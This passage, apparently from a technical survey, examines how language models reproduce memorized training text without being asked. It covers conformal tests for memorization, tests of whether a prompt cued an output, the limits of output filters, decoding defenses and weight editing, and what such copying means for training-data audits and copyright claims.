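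The researchers also examined a different song generator, YuE, whose weights are public. Its embeddings of the original and altered lyrics had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.71 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. They conclude that YuE represents sound more than meaning. But they took these embeddings from the input layer, before the model has processed the text, and averaged them over all the tokens. Two lyrics that share many words will have similar averages however they sound.

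The evidence that lyrics in general can cue a song is firmer. Given the exact words of Jay-Z's "Empire State of Mind" and a description of uplifting female pop, YuE still produced a melody that scored 0.85 against the original. In a listening test, 15 people rated how similar YuE's songs were to the originals. Median ratings were about 3 to 4 out of 5 for songs made from exact lyrics and less than 2 for songs made from reworded lyrics. The listeners did not rate any sound-alike versions.

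The results for video are only descriptive. When the researchers gave Google's video generator Veo 3 the altered lyrics of "Lose Yourself" and no description of a scene, it generated a male rapper in a hoodie in a dark urban setting, much like the original music video. They attribute this to memorization of the video, triggered by the sound of the words. Since many rap videos look like this, it could just as easily be the model's default output for anything that reads like rap. Testing new rap lyrics unlike the song would show which explanation is right, but the researchers did not report doing this.

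## How to test that output is memorized and the prompt did not point to it

Calling an output uncued reproduction means claiming that the model memorized the text and that the prompt did not point to it, and each claim needs separate evidence. A chatbot that recites a poem on request has memorized it, but the request was a cue. If a chatbot answers a question about kettles with a stock phrase about the weather, it had no obvious cue but may not have memorized anything. Researchers have to compare the text with similar text that the model has never seen to test memorization, and compare the prompt with other prompts to test whether it pointed to the text.

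### Comparing seen text with unseen text

A probability means little without something to compare it with. If a model gives a 50-token passage a probability of one in 100,000, that may be good evidence of memorization. A probability of one in two for a ten-token ending may only mean that the ending was easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues deal with this through a matched comparison:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test.
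2. Collect controls, which are passages that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the candidates in source, format and length.
3. Before looking at any results, fix one procedure for both groups, including how to prompt the model and how to score its response.
4. Decide how often a false claim is acceptable, and use the control scores to set a threshold.
5. Claim memorization only for candidates that score above the threshold.

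Suppose that researchers have 999 controls and accept a false-positive rate of 1%, so they would wrongly claim memorization for one unseen passage in 100. For each candidate they calculate a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (999 + 1)

The extra 1 on each side of the division counts the candidate itself. The researchers claim memorization if p is at most 0.01. If four controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005, and the candidate passes. It still passes with nine such controls, where p is exactly 0.01, but fails with ten, where p is 0.011. A candidate therefore has to score higher than the tenth-highest control.

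The method uses only ranks, so it doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. If the candidate were another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places pass, so such a passage would pass 1% of the time. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. A candidate that ranks above all 999 gets a p-value of 0.001, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would require at least 9,999 controls.

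The 1% is an average over all the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. One set may contain more predictable passages than another. By Cooper and colleagues' formula, the true rate for a particular set of 999 controls would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases.

### Short endings, long endings and failed tests

In a prefix test on Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 passages from before OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff with 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as seen ones. A study without the later passages as controls would have attributed all the matches to memorization.

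With 50-token endings, only one unseen passage matched, and it was not a real false positive because the later article contained older text that was in the training data.

Long endings also make the test more sensitive when researchers score each passage by its probability instead of counting only exact completions. Keeping the false-positive rate at 0.1% required a probability above 0.95 for ten-token endings, because the model could guess so many unseen ones, but only about 0.000009 for 50-token endings. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues counted 1.06% of the ten-token endings as memorized and 2.64% of the 50-token ones.

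A passage that fails the test may still be in the model, and a different prompt or score might have detected it. The test limits false claims of memorization but not missed cases. ChatGPT, for example, failed most prefix tests on passages that it had already recited. A failed test also doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data. Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold that Cooper and colleagues set with a later Finder novel.

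The controls can distort the result in either direction. If some of them were in the model's training data, they score high and raise the threshold, so the test misses real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. At the strictest setting, removing them raised the share of passages that counted as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test overcounts memorized passages.

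Some texts have no good controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, because there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle. The psalm that Llama 2 recited has the same problem. Recent religious verse could serve as a looser comparison if the researchers remove any quotations from scripture and report how loose the match is.

### When the prompt contains part of the answer

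One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", but also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained some words from the remark, so it supplied part of the answer.

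They raise a similar concern about Liu and colleagues' experiments with Murakami's novels. The plot summaries in the prompts may have supplied the words in some of the five-word matches. Repeating the test with novels the models had never seen would show how many matches come from the summaries.

A matched comparison corrects for help from the prompt if the controls receive the same help. If a prompt contains half of every passage, the control scores rise along with the candidate scores, and so does the threshold. Passing the test shows that a candidate is memorized, but not whether the prompt that first produced the text had pointed to it.

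### A cue test assembled from published methods

There is no standard test for whether a prompt pointed to a text. Researchers can build one from steps they have used separately, but the combination is an untested proposal.

A test can begin by measuring how much of the output the prompt already contains. Luo and colleagues scored this overlap for phone numbers and email addresses, and such a score can reveal cues that a reader would miss. Their models produced a named person's correct phone number only in Russian, and in those cases the prompt supplied an email address that already contained the digits. About 80% of the email addresses that the models recovered from a person's name were Gmail addresses, and most were simply based on the name.

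Luo and colleagues also found that a high probability for the correct details doesn't show memorization when the overlap is high, because the probability rose with overlap in much the same way whether or not those details had been in the training data. They conclude that a valid claim of memorization requires success without such overlap. That seems too strict, because a model can memorize a text and still need a cue to produce it. Overlap is better evidence of whether the prompt pointed to the output. Memorization can be tested by comparing the results with those for unseen controls that have the same amount of overlap.

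An embedding model can often detect when a prompt describes the text in other words, which comparing letters misses. Barbero and colleagues removed the template tokens before comparing embeddings, so that shared formatting would not count as similarity, and chose their similarity cut-off by reading examples. For a cue test, a better way to set the cut-off would be to use pairs of texts known to be unrelated.

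Even small differences in similarity may matter. Barmina and colleagues measured how close each prompt was to the nearest of 10,000 random training documents. On a scale where identical texts score 1, their related sentences were on average only 0.02 to 0.04 closer than the everyday ones, but they led to long matches two to seven times as often. The two sets also differed in genre, so similarity may not be the whole reason. Still, judging by impression that a prompt is "unrelated" is clearly not precise enough.

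Neither kind of comparison would have found the likely cue for Rob Price's phone number, because it was in the articles around the number and not in the number itself. If the training data is public, researchers should therefore also compare the prompt with the text that precedes each copy of the passage.

Similarity can only suggest a cue. To find out whether the prompt made a difference, researchers have to change it and recalculate the passage's probability. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, did something close to this with three chat models. They gave each model the opening of a web page and calculated the probability of the next 32 tokens. Then they put another document in front of the opening, either the most similar or the least similar in a collection of about 68,000. This separates two effects:

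effect of adding text = log P(ending | unrelated document, opening) − log P(ending | opening)

effect of its meaning = log P(ending | related document, opening) − log P(ending | unrelated document, opening)

With 32-token openings, adding the unrelated document cut the probability of the median ending to about 71% of its original value in Llama 3 8B and about 36% in Falcon 7B. In Llama, replacing the unrelated document with a related one cut the probability further, to about 29% of its value with the unrelated document. With 128-token openings, both changes in Llama were only a few per cent. A few endings became much more likely after the added text, and some met the threshold for memorization only then.

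The cue test therefore needs unrelated prompts as well as an empty one. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the effect of adding any text for the effect of what the text is about. The sizes of these effects may differ when cues are weaker, because the opening of the web page always provided a strong cue. Satvaty and colleagues based their threshold on how many attempts an attacker could make and didn't calibrate it on unseen text, so some of the endings may have been predictable without memorization.

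For a chat model, the template tokens are another possible cue. Barbero and colleagues found that these tokens moved a model's outputs towards its instruction data, whereas Satvaty and colleagues found that adding the template made memorized web text much less likely. Since the template can bring out some texts and suppress others, researchers should run every prompt both with and without it.

### A worked example with invented probabilities

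Suppose someone gives a chat model the sentence "Our kettle broke on 4 March", and the model replies with 50 tokens from an old newspaper notice calling an estate's creditors to a meeting. The notice has passed a matched comparison, so the model probably memorized it. Researchers then calculate the probability of those 50 tokens after several kinds of prompt, averaging over a few hundred prompts wherever a row allows it.

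The numbers in this table are invented. They give the expected copies of the notice per million outputs under each explanation.

| Prompt | Default output | Misdirected retrieval | Hidden cue (the date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original sentence without the template | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Broken kettle in other words, no date | 900 | 700 | 2 |
| Other subjects, same form, with a date | 1,000 | 2 | 800 |
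| Unrelated sentences, no date | 950 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty prompt | 3,000 | 1 | 1 |

The most useful comparison to begin with is between the original sentence and the unrelated ones. In the default-output column the ratio is

1,000 ÷ 950 ≈ 1.05

so the sentence made almost no difference. In the other two columns the ratio is 1,000, which means that something in the sentence selected the notice.

The rows that change one feature at a time show which feature triggered the notice. If the date is a hidden cue, sentences about other subjects still produce the notice when they include a date, and a sentence about a kettle without a date does not. If the subject activates the wrong text, the kettle sentence produces the notice and the dated sentences about other subjects do not. Removing the template makes little difference in any column. The template would be the cue if the notice followed almost every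 prompt that included it and disappeared without it.

Some of the paraphrases should avoid the word "kettle". If they all contain it, the word itself could be the cue, perhaps because the same newspaper page advertised kettles. The test can rule out only the cues that the paraphrases change, so output triggered by any other hidden cue will still look like misdirected retrieval.

Real results are likely to be less clear. A common text might appear 500 times per million after unrelated prompts and 1,000 times after the original, which could reflect a weak cue or ordinary variation between prompts. The conformal formula can help distinguish the two if it is applied to prompts instead of passages. Researchers would rank the original sentence among 999 unrelated sentences of the same form and length by how likely each makes the notice. If 200 of them make it at least as likely as the original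 does, p is 201 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.2, and there is little reason to think the original sentence pointed to the notice.

Sometimes a model writes a few sentences of its own before it begins to recite, as GPT-2 often did. Those sentences may cue the recitation. To check, researchers can delete the user's prompt, keep the model's opening sentences, and recalculate the probability of the recited text. If the probability hardly changes, the prompt influenced the recitation at most indirectly.

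These calculations require the model's probabilities, which most commercial chatbots don't provide, so researchers can only count outputs. At a rate of 1,000 per million, 10,000 outputs would contain about ten copies of the notice, and at 1 per million they would almost certainly contain none. Counting can therefore detect a thousandfold difference, but detecting a small one would take far more outputs.

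### Duplicates and repeated testing

Duplicated text can spoil both tests. A page published after the training cutoff may include a licence that appears thousands of times in the training data, which makes the page a bad control. Duplicates also complicate the cue test because each copy has different text around it, so almost any prompt about programming will resemble the text around some copy of a common licence. The first 50 tokens of the median long match in Barmina and colleagues' study occurred between 10 and 149 times in Common Pile, depending on the model and setting.

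The more passages researchers test, the more false claims of memorization they should expect. Suppose they test 1,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the model has memorized 20 of them. The other 980 should yield about ten false claims. Even if the test identifies all 20 memorized passages, about a third of the claims will be wrong.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable chance of error by the number of passages. It quickly becomes impractical. With 999 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so researchers who want at most a 5% chance of making any false claim could test only 50 passages.

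The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of claims that are false. To keep that share below 10% when testing 100 passages, researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.001, the next with 0.002 and so on. They find the last p-value within its limit and accept every passage up to that point. Cooper and colleagues point out that the procedure needs scores without ties, but common sampling settings give many passages a probability of exactly zero, which creates ties.

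A search that accepts any match makes many more comparisons than there are outputs. An output of 256 tokens contains 207 overlapping stretches of 50 tokens, so 10,000 outputs contain about 2 million. If one stretch in 100,000 matched the corpus by chance, the search would find about 20 false matches. Repeated sampling adds more comparisons. In Barmina and colleagues' study, 3.3% to 7.2% of the everyday sentences led to a long match at least once in ten attempts, several times the rate for single outputs.

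Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their 50-token minimum on matched unseen text. As a rough check, they searched the corpus for pieces of their own prompts, and the longest matches averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens. This is weak reassurance, because everyday sentences are rarely 50 tokens long and people write less predictably than models. A better control would search for the same outputs in two collections of equal size and similar content, one from the training data and one the model has never seen. The difference in the number of matches would estimate how many are due to memorization.

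The same control would help with phone numbers. When Luo and colleagues asked their largest model for lists of phone numbers, it produced 2,074 genuine ones, or 0.28% of the numbers it generated. Some of these may be lucky guesses, and checking the lists against an equal number of genuine phone numbers from outside the training data would show how many to expect.

### Live search and striking cases

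Repeating a question with a chatbot's web search turned off can give misleading evidence about whether an output was memorized. Satvaty and colleagues found that adding documents made some memorized endings less likely and others more likely, even when the documents were unrelated. If an output disappears when search is off, the search may have supplied the text itself, or it may have supplied other text that triggered the memory. The chatbot's logs are better evidence because they show whether a retrieved page contained the words.

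People investigate an output because it is striking and usually forget the many dull ones, which can bias the test. If researchers try 1,000 prompts, pick the one that makes a passage most likely and rank it against the other 999, they will get a p-value of 0.001 every time, even if the differences between the prompts are noise. They can use the striking case to form a hypothesis, but to test it they need new prompts, chosen before they calculate any probabilities.

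Fernando's phone number shows how the same bias affects a test of memorization. If a researcher with access to Gemini's probabilities compared his number with 999 random Spanish mobile numbers, his would probably have the highest probability, even if it was not in the training data and those digits were likely for some other reason. This is because people noticed Fernando's number only after Gemini had kept producing it. Fair controls would be other numbers that Gemini produces repeatedly and that Google can confirm were not in its training data.

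## Why filters on prompts and outputs miss it

Developers can try to keep memorized text from reaching users by filtering prompts, filtering outputs or changing the model's weights. In uncued reproduction the user hasn't asked for the text, so filtering prompts helps least.

### Prompts with nothing to catch

A prompt filter looks for requests for protected material, such as the lyrics of a song or a named person's address. The people who ended up calling Fernando had asked for a pharmacy or a bicycle shop, and a chatbot that refused such questions would be useless.

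In experiments by Barmina and colleagues, 72 everyday sentences led Comma to copy a long passage. Even a filter that recognised exactly those sentences would block 720 outputs, ten for each sentence, to stop 94 copies. It would also be of little use for new sentences, since nothing obvious sets the 72 apart.

Prompt filters do better with meaningless prompts, such as a word repeated hundreds of times, because these are easy to recognise and few users have a good reason to send them. But blocking them mostly protects against people who are testing the model, not against accidental reproduction.

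Instead of refusing prompts, a developer can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) told chat models not to reproduce existing text. The share of output that matched web pages fell from about 16% to about 6% for Llama 3.1, and by at least three percentage points for GPT and Claude models. The instruction applies whatever the user asks, so it also covers prompts that don't ask for existing text. However, the models still occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters in a row.

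In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) found that a similar instruction hardly reduced copying. But they tested base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about chatbots.

### What the output checks compare

An output filter compares what the model has written with an index of known text, regardless of why the text appeared. If Copilot writes out the GNU General Public License in an empty file, the filter finds the same match as it would if the programmer had asked for the licence. Output filters therefore suit this problem much better than prompt filters do, but they can only find text that someone has indexed.

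GitHub compares Copilot's suggestions and some of the surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on its site, looking for matches of about 150 characters. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot either discards a matching suggestion or shows where the code came from. The blocking option dates from June 2022, and GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as ignoring whitespace differences. According to GitHub, fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match.

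This check should work well for the recitation that Ziegler found in 2021, because all of it came from widely copied code. But the index differs from the training data. It excludes private repositories and code from other websites, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. If a model memorized code that its owner deleted before GitHub built the current index, the check may miss it.

Copilot also doesn't block matches everywhere. In February 2026 GitHub extended the check to its coding agent, which works in the background without a programmer approving each suggestion. The agent only highlights matches in its session logs, even when the user has chosen to block them (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026). Someone has to read the log to notice a copy, and a user who asked for something unrelated has little reason to look.

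Microsoft sells a similar check to companies that build AI products on its Azure cloud service. The text version covers recipes, lyrics, news and selected web content, and the web content comes only from the medical site webmd.com. These categories don't include psalms or strangers' phone numbers. The code version uses an index that ends on 6 April 2023, according to documentation still online in May 2026.

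Google publishes much less about its own check. Its *Troubleshooting guide* says that Gemini stops writing and gives the reason RECITATION when its output "may resemble certain data". The guide doesn't specify which data or how long a match has to be. Google advises developers to change the prompt or make the sampling more random when this happens. But Aerni and colleagues found that, with ordinary prompts, sampling randomness had a negligible effect on how much text the models reproduced.

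| Check | What it compares the output with | Length of match |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Public repositories on GitHub | About 150 characters |
| Microsoft, for text | News, webmd.com, lyrics and recipes | Over 200 characters for news and web pages; over 11 words for lyrics; at least 40 characters for stories and descriptions in recipes |
| Gemini | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI may also have a check. Aerni and colleagues noticed that its models occasionally stopped mid-sentence, which they interpreted as a safeguard against reproduction.

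### Common phrases and short numbers

These thresholds are long because chatbots often write short strings that also appear on the web. Aerni and colleagues gave models from four companies 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for a travel post or a tutorial on changing a tyre, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 characters, or eight to nine words. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text was part of such a match. For encyclopedia articles, the average across models was over 27%. Real conversations with older chatbots gave similar rates.

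These figures don't measure uncued reproduction. A tyre tutorial that repeats sentences from other tyre tutorials is still about what the user asked for, and many of the matches involve no memorized document. When the models wrote about news events from after their training, they still matched the web a little over half as much as they did for earlier events. Some matching strings were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" and, in a list in the 2024 version of the paper, a fragment about officials "speaking on condition of anonymity". Others appeared on only a handful of pages. On comparable tasks, people matched the web less than the models did, with a median of zero, although some film reviewers had copied whole reviews.

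A filter that blocked every 50-character match would be unworkable, because it would stop about half of the short stories that the models wrote for one set of prompts and more than half of the travel posts. Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a 100-character match, and about 0.01% contained a 1,000-character match. A threshold of 150 or 200 characters therefore avoids most false alarms.

A filter that looks for 150-character matches would catch a nine-digit Spanish mobile number only if the model also copied the text around it. When Gemini gave Fernando's number as a pharmacy's, the sentence linking the two was probably new, even if the number itself came from the training data.

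A separate filter could look for anything formatted like a phone number. Google seems to have some check on personal data, since *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, from the GeminiEx software library for using Gemini, lists sensitive personal information as a separate reason for stopping. But a person looking for a pharmacy wants its phone number, and a filter that blocks all phone numbers would block that one too. Letting only the right number through would require information about which number belongs to the pharmacy. Checking every number against a business directory might work, but that is closer to fact-checking than to detecting copies.

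The problem is much easier once someone has complained, because the company can then block that number in every answer, whether the user asked for a pharmacy or a mountain bike. It doesn't need to know why the model produced the number, or even whether the model memorized it.

A filter that ignores the prompt can also raise false alarms. In a forum post titled *finishReason*, a developer complains that Gemini's recitation check repeatedly cut off summaries of contracts and police reports that users had uploaded. Another thread, *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, describes the same error after a request for a simple database function. These complaints don't show how often the error occurs, and the check may have matched standard legal clauses in other documents. A filter could still avoid some of these errors by excluding text that the user supplied, as Aerni and colleagues did when they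 counted matches. This wouldn't weaken the filter against uncued reproduction, where the prompt doesn't contain the reproduced text.

### Near-copies and what came after exact matching

Even with a complete index, a filter that looks only for exact copies can miss memorized text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a filter called MemFree. Before the model wrote each token, MemFree checked whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model had to choose another.

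The researchers stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed item but occasionally flags an unlisted one. Leaving out sequences that occurred only once shrank it from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. This is sensible for default output, since licences and scripture exist in many copies. It is less suitable for the rarer passages that raise the most serious privacy concerns, such as any that Comma reproduced without a prompt after seeing them only once.

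MemFree greatly reduced copying, but the models sometimes changed a word or a punctuation mark and then continued the passage. A model that has to replace one token in ten still has the other nine as a cue for what comes next. Copilot's filter also let near-copies through, in some cases when the prompt was just a common piece of code and nobody had tried to avoid the filter. In models without a filter, researchers found up to twice as many memorized passages when they counted close copies as well as exact ones, though they warn that their measure of closeness produces both false positives and false negatives.

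Later methods change the model's probabilities during generation. *SCOPE* (2025) describes one that adds random noise to the scores of the most likely tokens, which breaks up memorized passages but can make the text less fluent and accurate. Another lowers the probability of words from a passage on a blocklist. In comparing such methods, He and colleagues built the blocklist by retrieving a single passage for each test. A system that uses the prompt to choose that passage will retrieve the wrong one whenever the output is unrelated to the prompt.

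He and colleagues' own method, Anchored Decoding, doesn't need an index. It combines two models, a capable one that may have memorized protected text and a "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text:

combined probability ∝ (safe probability)^(1 − w) × (capable probability)^w

The weight w ranges from 0, which uses only the safe model's probabilities, to 1, which uses only the capable model's. At each token, the system chooses the largest w that keeps the combined probabilities within an allowed distance of the safe model's. If the capable model gives a probability near 1 to a token that is unlikely under the safe model, as happens during recitation, w has to fall. The limit on the total distance holds for every prompt, including one unrelated to the output.

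How much protection the limit gives depends on the allowance per token. Suppose the safe model gives a passage a probability of q, and the system can spend an allowance of K (in natural-logarithm units) while writing it. The chance P of producing the passage is then at most about

P ≤ (K + 0.7) ÷ ln(1 ÷ q)

For a 50-token passage in which the safe model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, ln(1 ÷ q) is about 150. With an allowance of 0.1 per token, K is 5 if the answer begins with the passage, so P is at most 0.04. But the system can carry over unused allowance, so if the passage starts after 150 tokens of ordinary text, K could be as high as 20 and P as high as 0.14. With an allowance of 1 per token, the limit on P rises to 0.34 in the first case, and in the second the guarantee no longer limits P. He and colleagues tried allowances from 0.1 to 20, so at many of their settings the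 guarantee alone would not rule out a copy.

The measured results are better than these ceilings suggest. The tests used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and six pairs of models, each with one capable model and one safe model. At settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two, Anchored Decoding produced more accurate and fluent text than any other method. Exact-match blocking reached that level of protection for only one of the six pairs.

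These tests all supplied a strong cue, and most of the copying began early in the output. The system uses this pattern by reducing its initial allowance when the capable model assigns the prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does. An innocent question wouldn't trigger the reduction. The saved allowance is also largest late in an answer, which is a weakness if a model starts reciting after a few sentences, as GPT-2 did.

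The safe model can also reproduce its training data. Comma, one of the safe models tested, often copied long passages when it had no prompt. Copying openly licensed text may be acceptable under copyright, but that text can still contain someone's contact details.

### Edits that close one route

Changing the weights could in principle remove the text from the model, so that no prompt could bring it out. But most editing methods start with a prompt and the text it produced, so a developer has to discover the problem first. Even then, the edit may work only for that prompt.

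Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edit the feed-forward layers, which can be described as an associative memory of keys and values. They leave the keys unchanged and edit a few values so that those values stop promoting the memorized tokens. They tested this on 634 passages that OLMo 7B reproduced, making at most five changes per passage. They then generated 21 outputs from the original prompt and counted the passage as recoverable if any output came close to it. After the edits, 24.45% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 32.02% for REVS, an earlier method.

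The comparison depends on how thoroughly the researchers check the model's outputs. When they counted only the output the model produces by choosing the most likely token each time, REVS did better, with 12.62% against 14.51% for the new method. REVS also did better on the three other models they tested.

More editing leaves less text recoverable but does more damage. With up to 20 changes per passage, only 2.05% of the passages remained recoverable, but the edits disrupted 53% of the other contexts in which the model had correctly predicted the same tokens. Damage also builds up as developers remove more passages. After the five-change version was used to remove 100 passages, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 16.6 to about 69 on average. The increase ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. A company could not handle thousands of complaints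 this way.

Every recovery test used the original prompt, so the results don't show what other prompts would recover. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have removed the text. Caution is justified because Huang and colleagues recovered far more passages from supposedly cleaned models when they varied the prompts, and pruned image models reproduced pictures from new starting points.

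*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that an established editing method made a model's recall of nine memorized passages about 10,000 times weaker. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, detected signs of memorization exactly as well as before. The edit changed what the model wrote but left at least some trace of the passages inside the model. This doesn't prove that a different prompt could bring the passages out, because a trace can be enough to recognize a passage but not enough to write it.

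*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) proposes a more direct test for edited facts. The researchers train a single artificial prefix on many edited facts at once and check whether it restores the original answers. If the prefix also restores answers for facts it wasn't trained on, it can't have supplied those answers itself, so they must still be in the weights. This guards against the problem with optimised image embeddings, which can end up describing the picture they are meant to retrieve.

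Preventing memorization during training doesn't require knowing any prompt in advance. *Apertus* compared two methods of choosing tokens, and with both, recall of planted book passages stayed at the same level as for unseen books. But this approach can't help with a model already in use.

For those models, an edit needs testing on prompts unrelated to the one that revealed the problem. Suppose Google edited Gemini so that the pharmacy question no longer produced Fernando's number. One edit might be enough if questions about mountain bikes and mango deliveries produce it through the same neurons. Otherwise, each would need its own edit, and Google would have to find them all.

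## What it does to data audits and to legal claims about copying

Someone who finds their phone number or novel in a chatbot's answer may want to know whether the developer trained the model on it. A data-provenance audit tries to determine whether a model's training data included a given work or record. Outsiders can seldom see that data, so they usually have to infer the answer from how the model behaves.

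### Four kinds of audit

A prefix test is the most direct method. If a model completes a long, unpredictable passage, the passage was almost certainly in its training data in some form. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a passage was absent, since ChatGPT did poorly on passages it had already recited.

Auditors could also let the model write without a prompt and search the output for the work, but this is a slow way to find one particular text. If a model recites a passage in one of every 10 million unprompted outputs, an auditor needs about

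3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million outputs

to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Unprompted generation is better suited to learning what kinds of text a model reproduces.

Membership inference doesn't require the model to write the text at all. The auditor measures how well the model predicts a text, often in comparison with a second model, and treats an unusually high score as evidence that the text was in the training data:

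score = log P(text | audited model) − log P(text | comparison model)

Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data can detect passages that the model would practically never generate, but they have a mixed record. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that found flaws in how these tests were evaluated. In some evaluations, the texts from inside and outside the training data also differed in other ways, so a test could tell them apart without detecting whether the model had trained on them.

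Boilerplate that models reproduce without a cue is another source of error in data audits. If a news article ends with a common copyright notice, the notice will get a high score even if the developer never used that article. Auditors should therefore remove such text and score what is left.

A corpus search needs the training data itself, or a public substitute like the one Nasr and colleagues assembled. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a match. Liu and colleagues note that, to check whether test questions had leaked into training data, OpenAI looked for shared stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4 and Meta for shared stretches of eight tokens for Llama 3.

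Finding a match in the training data doesn't identify the copy that the model learned from. A chatbot might recite a poem in reply to a question about kettles, and a search might find the poem in 400 training documents, including the publisher's website, a licensed anthology and a pirate archive. Training on each copy adjusted the same weights, and the question doesn't indicate which one mattered. An auditor can narrow down the source only if the copies differ, for instance if the output contains a misprint that occurs in just one of them.

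Auditors can also use what developers disclose. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the models' training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, a company names the large public datasets it used and says whether it used licensed data or data from its own users. For websites it crawled itself, it lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

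The template doesn't require a list of individual works, so a summary can make a source plausible but can rarely confirm it. If Meta's summary listed Business Insider's domain, that would support the idea that its assistant learned Rob Price's number from the reporter's articles, though it could also have learned the number from another site that copied them. If the domain were missing, it could still be among the 90% of domains that Meta would not have to list.

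### Deleting a text and training again

The strongest way to show that a model learned a passage from a particular text is to remove the text, retrain the model and see whether it can still produce the passage. Liu and colleagues did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded each time it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.

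They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, which for the 1.6-billion-parameter model would be about 60,000. A much stricter filter removed any 50-token stretch of the data that shared even five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, and models trained on the remaining data still completed about 1% of the sequences.

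For every surviving sequence that the researchers looked up in the original data, they found near-copies that had escaped the filter, so the survivors were not evidence of creativity. With the strictest filter, famous quotations largely disappeared, while predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals remained. The model had memorized the quotations from other copies, whereas the predictable patterns were chance matches.

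These results probably overstate how often deletion fails for ordinary prose, because the researchers tested only the openings of documents, where licences and notices tend to appear. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2 and also found many licences and other boilerplate among the sequences the model completed. But boilerplate is what models most often reproduce without a prompt, so the finding is especially relevant to uncued output. A company could truthfully say it had removed a website's copy of a notice, and its model could still reproduce the notice because it had trained on thousands of slightly different copies.

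### Learning a text from scrambled versions

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching models a text without including any long stretch of it in the training data. They chose three recent pieces of about 1,000 characters each: part of a *New York Times* article, a social media post and a Google blog post. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, for example by replacing many tokens with random ones or randomly switching letters between upper and lower case. They then fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions.

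Many of the models could afterwards complete the original. Even the smallest did so word for word when about half the tokens in each version were random, because different versions preserved different tokens and together contained the whole text. Larger models generally did better. Splitting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed, so some ways of altering the data to avoid a long overlap work better than others.

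The same result suggests a possible weakness in Goldfish Loss, the training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. If the training data contains several near-copies of a passage and the method skips different tokens in each, the model may still learn every token. *Apertus* found no recall of its planted books, so the weakness may matter mainly for text with many slightly different versions.

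Cooper and colleagues object to the conclusion that reproducing a text is poor evidence of training on it. They argue that Liu and colleagues were wrong to count the reproduced sequences as unseen, because the training data contained near-copies of them. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as part of the training data if the data contains anything sufficiently close to it. A matched comparison, such as the conformal test, can then show that the model memorized the passage.

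This is a good answer to the deletion experiment. The quotations had near-copies in the data, and the Roman numerals should fail a matched comparison because models continue unseen lists just as well. It is a weaker answer to the scrambled texts. Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five tokens of difference when they measured near-exact copying of books, but a 50-token stretch with half its tokens replaced differs in about 25. The original would pass the conformal test even though nothing that close to it was in the training data. The test's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an unseen candidate comes from the same process as the controls, and here only the candidate had scrambled copies in the training data.

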